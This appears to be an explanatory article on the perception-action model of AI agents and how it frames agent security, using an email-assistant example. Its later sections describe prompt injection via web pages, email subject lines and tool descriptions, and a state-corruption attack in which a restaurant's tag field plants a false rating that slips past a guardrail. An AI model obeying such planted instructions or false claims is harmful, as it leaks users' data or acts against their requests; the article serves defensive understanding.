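# The perception-action model of AI agents and its use in security

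## The agent as a loop of inputs and actions

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a task in a loop. It takes in information, chooses an action, and takes in the result before choosing again. Most systems now called agents are built around a language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text. By itself, a language model gives one response to a prompt and stops. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the loop to distinguish an agent from a bare language model. The agent looks at the current state of its task, runs something such as a scanner or a database query, and reasons about the result to decide its next step. It may repeat this many times before it delivers an answer. Nie, Guo and colleagues also found that researchers use "agent"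 inconsistently, some for a single model with tools and others for whole teams of planners, executors and critics.

The perception-action model describes an AI agent by listing the information that reaches it and what it can read, change or send. Security analysts care about both lists because an outsider who wants to misuse an agent needs a way to give it input and an operation worth misusing. The division between inputs and actions is much older than language models.

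### The textbook agent

The standard definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which defines an agent in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot has cameras as sensors and motors as actuators. For a software agent, Russell and Norvig count keystrokes, file contents and network packets as sensory input, and displaying on a screen, writing files and sending packets as actions. A percept is the agent's input at a single instant, and the complete history of its percepts is its percept sequence.

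An agent function maps every possible percept sequence to an action. *Intelligent Agents* (2010), a set of University of Maryland course slides, gives it as f : P* → A, where P is the set of possible percepts, P* is the set of percept sequences of any length, and A is the set of actions. Russell and Norvig illustrate it with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. The function is then a table in which "left square, dirty" gives "suck" and "left square, clean" gives "move right". The table also needs a row for every sequence of two percepts (16 rows), three percepts (64 rows), and so on. For chess, Russell and Norvig put the table at no fewer than 10^150 rows. Nobody can write that down, so they distinguish the agent function, an external mathematical description of behaviour, from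 the agent program, the much smaller piece of code that produces the behaviour.

An agent's choice of action can depend on anything in its percept sequence, however old, and on whatever its designers built in, but on nothing else. An outsider can therefore steer the agent's choices only by tampering with its program or by placing something in the percept sequence.

David Poole and Alan Mackworth refine this model in *Agents and Environments*, a section of their AI textbook. They include the agent's past commands, as well as its percepts, in its history at a given time. They also distinguish a command from the action that follows. For example, a household shopping agent may issue a command to buy 12 rolls of toilet paper at $2.10, but the purchase may fail because the shop has run out or the price has changed.

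For an agent that works on somebody's request, these pieces fit into one line:

a_t = f(u, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, ..., o_t)

Here u is the user's request, o_1 to o_t are the observations up to step t, a_1 to a_{t-1} are the agent's earlier actions, and a_t is the action it takes now. Russell and Norvig would treat the request as one more percept. Writing it separately marks a difference in authority, because the user is entitled to set the task, while an observation may come from anyone. The notation does not ensure that the software enforces this difference, and much of the trouble with language-model agents arises when it doesn't.

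*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) splits the same function into a perception function and a policy. It defines a language-model agent as a tuple (S, A, Ω, Π, Δ), where S is the set of states the agent can be in, A is the set of actions, and Ω is the set of observations that come back from executed actions. The perception function Π turns an observation into a state, and the policy Δ takes the user's instruction u and the state and returns an action. In each turn of the loop, the policy returns an action a_i = Δ(u, s_i), the action produces an observation ω_i, and the perception function gives the next state, s_{i+1} = Π(ω_i).

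The split between perception and action is useful because an agent can fail at either one. It can misread an accurate message, or read it correctly and choose a bad action. The split also shows where to add a check. Wang and colleagues built a rule language whose rules apply after the policy picks an action but before the action is executed. For example, a $100 transfer to "Bob" requires the user's approval if Bob is not a verified family member.

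Taken literally, though, the tuple has no memory. Π depends only on the latest observation, so an agent that read an email at one step and a web page at the next would no longer have the email when it acted again. Poole and Mackworth avoid this with a function that computes the new state from the old state and the new percept. The same fix works here if the state is the whole record so far, starting with o_1, and every turn appends to it: s_{i+1} = (s_i, a_i, ω_i). If ω_i is then renamed o_{i+1}, Δ(u, s_t) is the same as f(u, o_1, a_1, ..., o_t).

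### How a language model fills the places

Russell and Norvig have another short equation, agent = architecture + program. In their scheme the architecture makes the percepts available to the program, runs the program, and passes its choices on to the actuators. In a language-model agent the architecture is the harness, the ordinary software around the model, and the model does the work of the program. (Where the agent ends and its environment begins is partly a matter of choice.)

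The loop begins when the harness assembles the context, the sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) that the model receives before it produces its next output. The context contains the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and everything that has happened so far. The model then produces text. If the text is a tool call, meaning the name of a function with values for its arguments, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the end of the context, and gives the longer context to the model. If the text is an ordinary reply without a tool call, the harness delivers it and the loop ends.

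The model never touches a file or a mail server. It emits text, and the harness turns some of that text into effects, much as Poole and Mackworth's command comes before the purchase and can differ from it. The model and harness can also be separated in practice. Codex, OpenAI's software development agent, has a harness of this kind that, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), is not tied to one language model.

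In the formula, f takes the whole history as its argument, but every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, covering both input and output. OpenAI points out in its description of the Codex loop that the context grows as the conversation goes on, and that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, enough to exhaust the window. The harness then has to shorten or drop old material. Poole and Mackworth had already noted that any agent has direct access only to its current percepts and what it has remembered, not to its history. By cutting material, the harness therefore also determines which observations can still affect the next action.

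The usual historical reference for this loop is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022), short for reasoning and acting. It describes an agent that at each step receives an observation o_t and takes an action a_t according to a policy π(a_t | c_t), where the context c_t is the sequence (o_1, a_1, ..., o_t). The formula above, a_t = f(...), adapts this one by giving the user's request its own symbol, separate from the context. The equals sign is a simplification, because π is a probability distribution over actions. Language models usually sample from such a distribution, so the same context can lead to a different action on a second run.

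Yao and colleagues added all of language to the set of actions. They let the model write a "thought" between actions, such as a plan or a note on what the last search failed to find. A thought lengthens the context but does not affect the environment or return an observation. For a security analyst, it is not an action because the harness does not execute it, although it can shape the actions that follow.

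The question-answering experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google language model, unchanged and prompted with a handful of worked examples written by people. The model had three tools: one returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or the names of similar pages if the page did not exist; another found the next sentence on the page that contained a given string; and the last submitted an answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages, the agent got 27.4% exactly right, compared with 25.7% without thoughts and 29.4% with reasoning but no tools. On FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against Wikipedia, the full loop scored highest at 60.9%, compared with 58.9% without thoughts and 56.3% without tools.

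Those differences are modest, and the breakdown of errors is more instructive. Yao and colleagues sorted failed HotpotQA attempts by hand and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model had no tools and for none of the failures in the sample when it ran in the loop. But 23% of the loop's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful and disrupted its later reasoning, even though nobody was attacking the agent. Tools make an agent depend less on what its model memorised and more on what the tools return.

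*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes *ReAct*'s gains on tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game of household chores, to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems rather than to the alternation of thought and action. Changes as trivial as putting synonyms into the examples disrupted the results. This is a serious objection to treating the thoughts as evidence of planning, but the agent can still be described as a loop. An agent whose written reasoning contributes nothing still receives observations and issues tool calls, and Nie and colleagues (2026) list ReAct among the ways current security agents decide what to do next.

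The main change since 2022 has been in the tools. The three Wikipedia functions could not edit a page, message a stranger or open a private file, so the worst outcome of a model failure was a wrong answer.

### An email assistant with five tools

Consider an assistant that works inside one person's email account. Its harness offers the model five tools:

- `search_inbox` takes search words and returns the sender, subject line and identifier of each matching message.
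- `read_message` takes an identifier and returns the full text of that message.
- `fetch_page` takes a web address and returns the text of the page.
- `save_note` stores a short text, which the harness places in the context at the start of every later task.
- `send_message` takes a recipient, a subject and a text, and sends an email from the user's account.

The user's request, u, is "Find the message about Thursday's workshop and send Priya the address and the nearest tram stop." Before the loop begins, the harness puts u in the context along with the starting material, o_1: the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the five tools, today's date, and one note from an earlier task with Priya's email address.

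1. From u and o_1 the model produces a_1, a call to `search_inbox` with the words "workshop Thursday". The harness runs the search and adds o_2 to the context: two messages, one from Dana, who is organising the workshop, and one a newsletter.
2. The next action, a_2, is a call to `read_message` with the identifier of Dana's message. The result, o_3, gives the street address of a community hall and a link to the hall's web page for directions.
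3. The message does not mention a tram stop, so a_3 is a call to `fetch_page` with Dana's link. The text of the page comes back as o_4, and the name of the stop is in it.
4. With both facts in the context, the model produces a_4, a call to `send_message` with Priya's address and two sentences of text. The harness sends the email and adds a confirmation, o_5.

A short reply to the user, a_5, contains no tool call and ends the loop.

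Nothing went wrong here, but the user typed very little of what the assistant used. Dana picked the web page that the assistant opened at step 3. Whoever maintains the hall's website supplied the tram stop, and Priya's address came from a note that the assistant had written on an earlier day. All of these sources influenced the email, and an assistant that ignored them all would be useless.

The assistant's two lists follow from the tools and the harness. It receives:

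- the user's request and any later messages from the user
- the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the date
- notes from earlier tasks
- sender names and subject lines from searches
- the text of emails
- the text of web pages
- confirmations and error messages from the tools

And it can:

- search the whole inbox
- read any message in it
- send a request to any web address
- store a note that will be in the context of later tasks
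- send any text to any email address, in the user's name
- reply to the user

The second list covers much more than the workshop request required. That task took one search, one message, one page and one recipient, but an analyst records what the assistant could do with its tools, not just what it did in one task. The same tool can also belong on both lists. Calling `read_message` is an action, and the text it returns is an input to the next decision.

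### Who can influence the agent, and to what effect

Security engineers classify harm by the property that it destroys. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those who are entitled to it; the assistant would breach it by emailing a medical letter from the inbox to a stranger. Integrity means that data, decisions and actions change only in ways that somebody has authorised. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a paper that the AI company Perplexity adapted from its answer to a US government inquiry, count deleted files and unintended emails as breaches of integrity, and also some quieter ones. An agent may buy from one vendor when another sells the same quality for less, or give its user misleading information on which the user later acts. (The customary third property is availability, which an agent loses when it stalls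 or runs out of resources.)

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes prompt injection as an attempt to get the model to do something the user did not ask for by placing instructions in external content. The newsletter in the workshop example could have carried such instructions in its subject line, and they would have entered the context at o_2 without anybody opening the message. Fortune (2025) gives the example of a web page containing commands, invisible to a human reader, for an agent to share the user's emails.

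This works because u and o_2, which are separate arguments in the formula, are parts of one sequence in the context. A set of UT Austin lecture slides describes the user's request and the attacker's text as the same kind of tokens, and cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot through which a single email caused the assistant to leak files. The underlying weakness, according to Li and colleagues, is that language models cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted data. Fortune reported in December 2025 that OpenAI expects some of these attacks on AI browsers to persist. In a March 2026 paper, OpenAI wrote that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people with plausible stories, which makes them hard to catch by searching for suspicious strings.

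If some injected text will get through, the agent's permissions matter more. Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. For the workshop request, the assistant did not need `save_note` or permission to write to anyone but Priya. The rule was hard to apply here because nobody knew before step 2 which web page the task would need. Li and colleagues observe that agents often need broad access to be useful, and argue that least privilege needs adapting to software whose behaviour changes as it runs.

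Listing inputs and actions separately lets an analyst work out who can influence the agent from the first list and what that influence could cause from the second. Li and colleagues similarly divide the effects of an agent's architecture. It determines both which inputs an attacker can reach and which data and actions are in scope, and therefore what the consequences of a failure can be. The UT Austin slides, which credit OpenAI for the framing, pair an untrusted source with a "dangerous sink", a place such as a shell, a file system or a network connection where text produces an effect.

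An analyst needs both the list of inputs and the list of actions to judge the risk. Anyone who knows the user's email address can put text in front of the assistant, but the possible harm depends on which actions the assistant can take. If it could only search, read and reply to its own user, a hostile newsletter might make it give a false answer but could not make it forward the inbox. If it can also use `send_message`, the newsletter might make it forward the inbox.

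## Where the agent ends and its environment begins

A call to the email assistant's `save_note` tool is an action if the stored notes are part of the assistant's environment, but not if they are part of the assistant. The same question of what is part of the agent arises for every input and action on an agent's two lists. Inputs cross into the agent and actions cross out of it, so neither term has a definite meaning until someone decides where the agent ends.

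### Three boundaries around one assistant

The narrowest useful boundary includes only the language model in the agent. The model takes the context as input and outputs text. The harness is then part of the environment, and the developer's instructions are an input, just as a stranger's email is. A call to `save_note` is an action because the model outputs it as text and it leads to a change outside the model.

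A wider boundary encloses both the model and the harness, so assembling the context and dropping old material from it now happen inside the agent. The note store is still outside, so `save_note` is still an action, and a note becomes an input again when the harness loads it for a later task.

The widest boundary encloses what a customer would call the product: the model, the harness, the note store and the credentials (the login tokens that let the harness use the mail account). Saving a note is now an internal change, much like a person remembering something. The harness loading the note the next day is also internal, so the note disappears from both lists.

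| Boundary | Inputs | `save_note` | What an analyst can overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | everything in the context | action | what a tool call can do with the user's credentials |
| Model and harness | user messages, tool results, stored notes | action | what the harness adds to the context or cuts from it |
| Whole product | user messages, emails, web pages | internal change | notes that carry outside text into later tasks |

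Every row describes the same software. An analyst who used only the product boundary would leave notes off the list of inputs, even though a note can contain a sentence from a stranger's web page. With only the model boundary, the analyst would see `send_message` as a few lines of text and could easily forget that the harness will send them from the user's account.

It therefore makes sense to list inputs at the edge of the model, where all the text that can affect its next choice appears, and actions at the outer edge of the harness, where text turns into effects. The assistant's two lists already do this. Tool descriptions and the date count as inputs only when the boundary is drawn around the model, while the harness sends the request to a web address.

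The choice of boundary matters even more when a product contains several agents. *AgentFlow* (2026), a paper on analysing agent programs without running them, gives the example of a research agent that can search the web and an operations agent that can send email, subject to approval. The research agent can hand its task to the operations agent, and the two share memory through a stored session. If an analyst draws the boundary around the research agent alone, the system can read web pages but not send email, whereas the whole program can do both. *AgentFlow* also warns that conventional program analysis, which follows function calls and variables, can miss the handover and the shared session because the agent framework creates those connections.

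### Choosing a boundary

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards, counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment (chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*). A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to its environment, as do a person's muscles. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. A person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works, for example, and still be unable to solve it.

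Drawing the agent's boundary around the model fits Sutton and Barto's rule well. The model produces its own text, but the harness can refuse a tool call and the mail server can reject a message. A boundary around the product could include the note store, since the harness can write anything there. The credentials are harder to place, because the mail provider issues them and can revoke them, so the product holds them without fully controlling them. A boundary that includes them is too wide under the rule, but it may be the right one for somebody asking what a stolen copy of the product could do.

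Sutton and Barto write that the boundary between agent and environment can sit at different places for different purposes, and that in a complicated robot one agent's high-level decisions may be part of the state that a lower-level agent faces. In one exercise, they ask where the boundary lies when a person drives a car. The driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the torque on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of destination. They leave the student to decide whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer. The boundary may also move over time. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent's control and understanding of its environment grow.

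In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a reference frame, a set of commitments that the observer brings. They start from a definition with four conditions: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer needs a separate commitment to judge each condition.

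In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Nan Jiang gives the example of a learning algorithm that processes its observations with a neural network. The agent's boundary can go around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers, and this choice can change quantities such as the best available policy. As for goals, even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° fits the description "has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°".

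Abel and colleagues' condition about the source of an action matters for prompt injection. Suppose hidden text in a newsletter causes the assistant to forward a private email. The source could be the model, which produced the tool call, or the person who wrote the newsletter. Abel and colleagues draw on work by Zachary Kenton and others, who found that the answer depends on the variables in the causal model. An analyst may need both answers, the first to decide where to put a check and the second to decide whom to keep out.

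Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they neither rigorously define a reference frame nor give a formal proof. They also acknowledge that the choice of boundary may seem different in kind from the other three commitments, because it settles which system is under discussion. Security analysis needs only the part of their argument about the boundary. Once an analyst has fixed the boundary, whether `save_note` crosses it is a matter of fact. But a claim such as "this agent cannot change stored data" is incomplete until the analyst states which boundary it refers to.

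### How much inputs and actions influence each other

Once the boundary is set, we can measure how strongly the agent's observations influence its actions and how strongly its actions influence its later observations. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) calls the first plasticity and the second empowerment, and measures both in bits.

The measure builds on two standard quantities. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, so a fair coin has 1 bit and four equally likely messages have 2 bits. The mutual information I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) is how much learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Mutual information is the same in both directions, which is a problem for an agent in a loop, where observations influence actions and actions influence observations.

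Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two by following the order of events. For an agent that observes first and then acts, the directed information from n observations to n actions is

I(O_{1:n} → A_{1:n}) = Σ_{i=1}^{n} I(O_{1:i}; A_i | A_{1:i−1})

Each term gives the information that the observations so far carry about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions already reveal. In the other direction, an action can affect only later observations, so the sum starts at the second step:

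Σ_{i=2}^{n} I(A_{1:i−1}; O_i | O_{1:i−1})

The two sums add up exactly to the mutual information between the whole sequence of observations and the whole sequence of actions.

Massey's version needs two sequences of equal length that start at the first step. Abel and colleagues generalise it so that one can ask, for example, how much Monday's messages influenced Thursday's actions. For observations from step p to step q and actions from step r to step s, they define

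I(O_{p:q} → A_{r:s}) = Σ_{i=max(p,r)}^{s} I(O_{p:min(q,i)}; A_i | O_{1:p−1}, A_{1:i−1})

If something earlier influenced both Monday's messages and the later outcome, the extra condition on O_{1:p−1}, the observations before Monday, keeps that earlier influence from being counted as an effect of the messages.

For one agent in one environment, plasticity is the directed information from observations to actions, and empowerment is the directed information from actions to observations. An analyst can also take the highest plasticity across a set of environments, or the highest empowerment across a set of agents, to measure what could happen rather than what does. Plasticity over a chosen window is positive exactly when the observations in the window reduce uncertainty about at least one action in it. An agent that follows a fixed script has zero plasticity, whatever it observes.

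#### The mirror result

The main theorem is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. It holds for any single agent and environment that take turns exchanging symbols from a shared finite set of actions and a shared finite set of observations, each with at least two members. Both sides of each equation must refer to the same time intervals.

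Abel and colleagues define an environment as a function that maps the history so far to probabilities for the next observation, just as an agent maps it to probabilities for the next action. Swapping the names of the sets of actions and observations therefore turns an agent into an environment, and vice versa. In their example, Alice and Bob play poker and Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so Alice's influence over Bob is the same quantity as Bob's responsiveness to Alice.

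The theorem is thus close to a relabelling, but it has a useful consequence: an assistant that responds more to its mail also gives the people who write that mail more influence over it, because the two are the same quantity. This quantity is a total for the whole environment, which includes the user, Dana, the owner of the hall's website and any attacker, so it doesn't show how much influence each of them has.

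#### The tension between plasticity and empowerment

A second theorem limits the sum of the two quantities. Take one agent and one environment, a window of N_A actions and a window of N_O observations, and measure the influence in both directions between those same windows. Then

empowerment + plasticity ≤ min{N_A log₂|A|, N_O log₂|O|}

where |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. The sum on the left equals a single conditional mutual information, which cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence. (The paper writes the window lengths as differences between the first and last steps, which would make the limit zero for a single step. Counting the steps avoids this.)

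Abel and colleagues show that an agent can reach the limit. In their construction, the environment emits random symbols and the agent copies each one as its action. Plasticity then equals the limit and empowerment is zero. Their proof assumes that there are at least as many possible observations as actions, and that the observation window is at least as long as the action window. By symmetry, a similar construction makes empowerment equal the limit and plasticity zero.

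A mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever, illustrates the trade-off. At one end, the lever does nothing and coin tosses control the light, so the mouse can learn the most from watching it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing from the light beyond what it has already determined itself. In the rooms between, the lever works some of the time.

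The tension applies only when both quantities are measured over the same pair of windows, so an agent can read for a while and then act. It is also a weak constraint on an agent with a rich set of actions. If `send_message` can carry 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit for one call is about 16,600 bits, as long as the agent's observations are just as varied. An assistant can therefore be easy to influence and still be able to do a great deal.

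### One bit can decide a large payment

Consider an assistant that makes a single decision about an invoice. One of four equally likely messages arrives, and the assistant then either pays the invoice or holds it. The message has an entropy of log₂(4) = 2 bits. The action has only two possible values, so its entropy is at most log₂(2) = 1 bit, and the message can convey at most 1 bit to the action. The amount it does convey depends on the assistant's rule:

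- If the assistant pays after two of the messages and holds after the other two, the action has 1 bit of entropy and the message removes all of it. The plasticity is 1 bit.
- If it pays after only one of the four, the action is easier to predict in advance, and the plasticity falls to 0.81 bits.
- If it tosses a coin and ignores the message, the plasticity is 0.
- If it always pays, the plasticity is also 0.

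The assistant that always pays scores zero and is the worst choice to handle invoices. The measure also doesn't account for the stakes. A decision to pay $200,000 and a decision to archive a newsletter can each depend on one bit.

Averaging can also hide an attack. Suppose the assistant pays only when a message contains a particular phrase, and one ordinary message in a million contains it. The assistant's plasticity on ordinary mail is then about 0.00002 bits, but an attacker who knows the phrase can send it at will. The plasticity rises to 1 bit if the analyst takes the maximum over a set of environments that includes one where half the messages contain the phrase. The result depends heavily on which environments the analyst thinks to include. Abel and colleagues show that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because nothing the agent observes could have turned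 out otherwise.

They also leave efficient ways of estimating these quantities to future work. For now, the theory is more useful for setting limits than for scoring risk. In the invoice example, a message can only affect which of two outcomes occurs, however long or cleverly written it is, but an analyst still has to judge how bad each outcome would be.

### The objection that perception and action are one process

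The perception-action model treats taking in information and acting on it as separate steps. Psychologists and philosophers have objected to this separation for more than a century.

In *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), John Dewey criticised the idea that behaviour consists of a stimulus, some processing in the brain, and a response. The standard example was a child who sees a candle, reaches for it, burns a finger and pulls back. Dewey replied that the sequence begins with the act of looking, not with a sensation of light, and that movements of the body, head and eyes help to determine what the child sees. Seeing then guides the hand as it reaches. The burn changes what the child sees next time, because the light now means pain. Dewey concluded that the process is a circuit rather than an arc, and that "stimulus" and "response" are roles that events play in an activity, with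 one event able to play either or both. Cognitive scientists still use the paper frequently, according to *Deweyan Reflex Arc* (Dong and Chen, 2022).

The psychologist James Gibson developed a related view of vision, in which animals pick up information directly and help to produce it by moving. Walking forward, for example, creates a pattern of flow across the retina that contains information about the walker's direction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* explains. Gibson also argued that animals perceive affordances, the opportunities for action that their surroundings offer them. A chair affords sitting to an adult but not to a fish. An older tradition, which goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, holds that the brain infers a picture of the world from sensory signals. Norman (2002) argues that the two theories are compatible because they describe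 different aspects of vision.

The philosopher Susan Hurley gave the target of these criticisms its best-known names, the "input-output picture" and the "classical sandwich", in which thought is the filling between perception and action. Hurley (2001), in *Perception and Action*, identifies two assumptions behind it, that causation runs mainly from perception to action and that perception and action are only means to each other. Noe (2006), in *Precis of Action in perception*, compares the second assumption to carrying a camera to a good viewpoint, which makes the photograph possible but is not part of it. Hurley notes that ecological theories such as Gibson's reject the first assumption but keep the second. She rejects both. On her view, perception and action depend on the same circular processes below the level of the conscious person, and may therefore be connected more deeply than as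 means to an end.

Engineers have also built control systems with no central planner between sensing and acting. LibreTexts' *Horizontal Layers of Control* describes how the roboticist Rodney Brooks arranged a robot's control system in layers that link sensing directly to acting.

### Do these objections matter for security?

A security analyst can reply that the model only needs to divide interfaces and implies nothing about minds. This reply works well against Hurley. According to *Self emerges from the myths*, a Times Higher Education review of her book, one of her complaints is that the input-output picture equates a person's perception and action with lower-level causal inputs and outputs. A rule that restricts who can receive a `send_message` call refers only to causal outputs, so it does not depend on equating the two. The reply also applies to Brooks's robots, since someone could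 feed false signals to their sensors or switch off their motors.

Dewey's argument is harder to dismiss because it applies to any division of a continuous process into parts. But he allows the division when it is relative to some end, and security has one, such as keeping a mailbox's contents private. Software also differs from the child with the candle because the harness runs each tool call and receives each result at a definite point in its code, where a programmer can add a check.

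Even so, two of Dewey's points apply to the email assistant. One is that an agent's actions help determine its inputs. The assistant received the text about the tram stop only because it chose to open Dana's link. To list every possible input, an analyst therefore has to look at the assistant's actions too, since `fetch_page` makes any public web page a possible source.

An input's effect depends on what the agent is already doing. Dewey observed that a sudden noise is a different experience for someone reading a book than for someone keeping watch on a dark night. Likewise, an assistant may read a message that says "please forward this to accounts". It should report the request if the user asked for a summary, but carry it out if the user asked it to deal with the message, so a filter that examines only the sentence cannot distinguish the two cases.

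Gibson's idea of affordances helps explain why giving an agent a new tool can make old data dangerous. A link in an old email is just a string of characters to an assistant that cannot open web pages. If the developer later adds `fetch_page`, the assistant can open that link, and a message that was harmless when it arrived may no longer be.

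## What the agent receives

Agents in general have eight main input channels, and the important fact about each is who can write to it. The email assistant has five tools and works alone, so it uses only some of these channels.

| Input channel | What arrives | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | the developer's standing instructions | the developer, and anyone whose text the harness inserts there |
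| User message | requests, pasted text, attached files | the user, and the authors of anything the user pastes or attaches |
| Tool descriptions | the name, purpose and arguments of each tool | the supplier of the tool |
| Tool results | emails, web pages, search results, error messages | the tool's operator, and everyone whose content the tool returns |
| Retrieved documents | passages that the harness looks up and adds without a tool call | everyone who can add or edit a document in the collection |
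| Stored notes | text from earlier tasks | the agent, and indirectly the authors of what it read at the time |
| Screenshots | images of a screen that the agent operates | everyone whose content is on the screen, including advertisers |
| Messages from other agents | requests, reports, shared files | whoever runs the other agent, and everyone who can write to its inputs |

In almost every row, the person or program that delivers a text may not be its author. If the user pastes a supplier's letter into a request, the supplier's words arrive in the user message. If the assistant saves a stranger's sentence in a note, that sentence looks like the assistant's own work when the note is read back. An outside supplier can also plant instructions in tool descriptions, which are easy to mistake for part of the program.

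Some channels are also harder for an attacker to reach than others. Changing the system prompt usually requires access to the developer's code, but an attacker can put text in the results of `search_inbox` by sending an email with that text in the subject line.

### One sequence of tokens

Most harnesses at first keep these channels apart by storing the conversation as a list of entries, each labelled with a role such as system, user or tool. To build the context, the harness joins the entries end to end and turns each label into a marker at the start of its entry. Developers train models to prioritise the system prompt over user messages, and user messages over tool results. This training makes a model likely to follow that order, but no code enforces it, because the markers are only tokens in the sequence.

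Databases once had a similar weakness. Websites pasted a visitor's input into a database command, and a visitor who typed part of a command could change what the database did. The remedy was to send the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. An ordinary language model has no separate input for data, but some researchers are trying to give it one. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) cites a design called ASIDE that represents instructions and data differently inside the model. It also cites work by Charles Ye and others on how a model can internally treat text that imitates a user's message as a real one.

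Even perfect labels for the eight channels would be too coarse, because one tool result can contain text from many authors. Kariyappa and colleagues at NVIDIA give the example of a browser tool that flattens an article, its advertisements, the site's menus and the readers' comments into one run of text. The model has to infer from the wording who wrote which part. A person looking at the same page would know from experience with websites that the publisher did not write the advertisement. Kariyappa and colleagues call this missing information the agent perception gap. Closing it fully would require labels that stay with each piece of data as it moves through the system.

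### Instructions on public web pages

In April 2026 Google published a search of the public web for prompt injections. It used Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion pages each month. Google first searched for well-known phrases from such attacks, then used its Gemini model to check whether each passage looked out of place on its page, and then had people review the results. Google needed this filtering because most of the early matches were harmless, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

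Much of what remained was not criminal. Some site owners had hidden joke instructions to change an assistant's tone, and others asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Some sites told AI agents to stay away, and at least one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading, which would waste their resources. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete the files on a user's machine. These were crude, and Google thought most came from individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

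The malicious category grew by 32% between the November 2025 and February 2026 snapshots. Google's post does not give the number of pages behind that percentage, so this could be a small increase from a low base. The archive also leaves out most social media. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* notes that reviews, comments and hidden text can all carry instructions, so someone can inject instructions into a site they don't own. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the same month, also treats web pages as untrusted input to systems that browse and act.

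Google's method has a more basic limit. It starts by searching for phrases that address an AI system, so it misses attacks that contain no such phrases, such as a plain false statement.

### A false claim can replace an instruction

Kariyappa and colleagues illustrate this with a food-delivery agent. The user asks it to order mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The platform lists Honest Bowl with a rating of 4.5 and Attacker Noodles with 3.9. Each merchant can edit the "tags" field of its own entry, which is meant for short descriptions of the food.

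In one version of the attack, the owner of Attacker Noodles uses the tags to tell the agent to ignore other restaurants and order from this one. The agent attempts the order, but a guardrail blocks it. The guardrail is a second language model that compares each proposed action with the user's request, so it can detect that the order came from an instruction in the data.

In the other version, the owner writes in the same field that the platform's rating for the restaurant is now 4.9. The agent compares 4.9 with 4.5 and orders from Attacker Noodles. The guardrail approves, because the user wanted the highest-rated restaurant and the order fits everything in the agent's context.

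This second attack is state corruption. In the formula a_t = f(u, o_1, a_1, ..., o_t), prompt injection makes the agent treat part of an observation as if it were the request u. Under state corruption, the agent still follows u but applies it to altered facts, so its action will pass a check for whether it serves u. Kariyappa and colleagues class state corruption as a form of indirect prompt injection, which arrives in outside content, but a defence against one of these two attacks can miss the other.

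The email assistant is open to the same attack. If the newsletter in the workshop example contained a false new email address for Priya, the assistant might send her message to a stranger while carrying out the user's request as it understood it.

Kariyappa and colleagues define the fault by whether the source has the authority to make a claim, not by whether the claim is true. A merchant has no authority to report the platform's ratings, so its claim that the rating had risen to 4.9 would be a fault even if it were true. This definition helps defenders because they often cannot check whether a claim is true but can usually find out who wrote it.

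### How PIPES screens a tool result

PIPES (Provenance-Informed, Prior-Enforced Screening) applies this idea to each tool result before it enters the context. It first splits the result into units it can screen separately. The way it splits them depends on the tool.

A restaurant listing has stable fields, so PIPES treats each field as a unit. It checks numbers, yes/no values and fixed options with ordinary code, then treats them as trusted reference data. Names, descriptions and tags can contain any text, so a language model assesses them. Each of these text fields has a contract that states who controls it and what it should contain. Kariyappa and colleagues expect tool developers to publish these contracts eventually. For their tests, they generated the contracts in advance from the tools' documentation and sample values.

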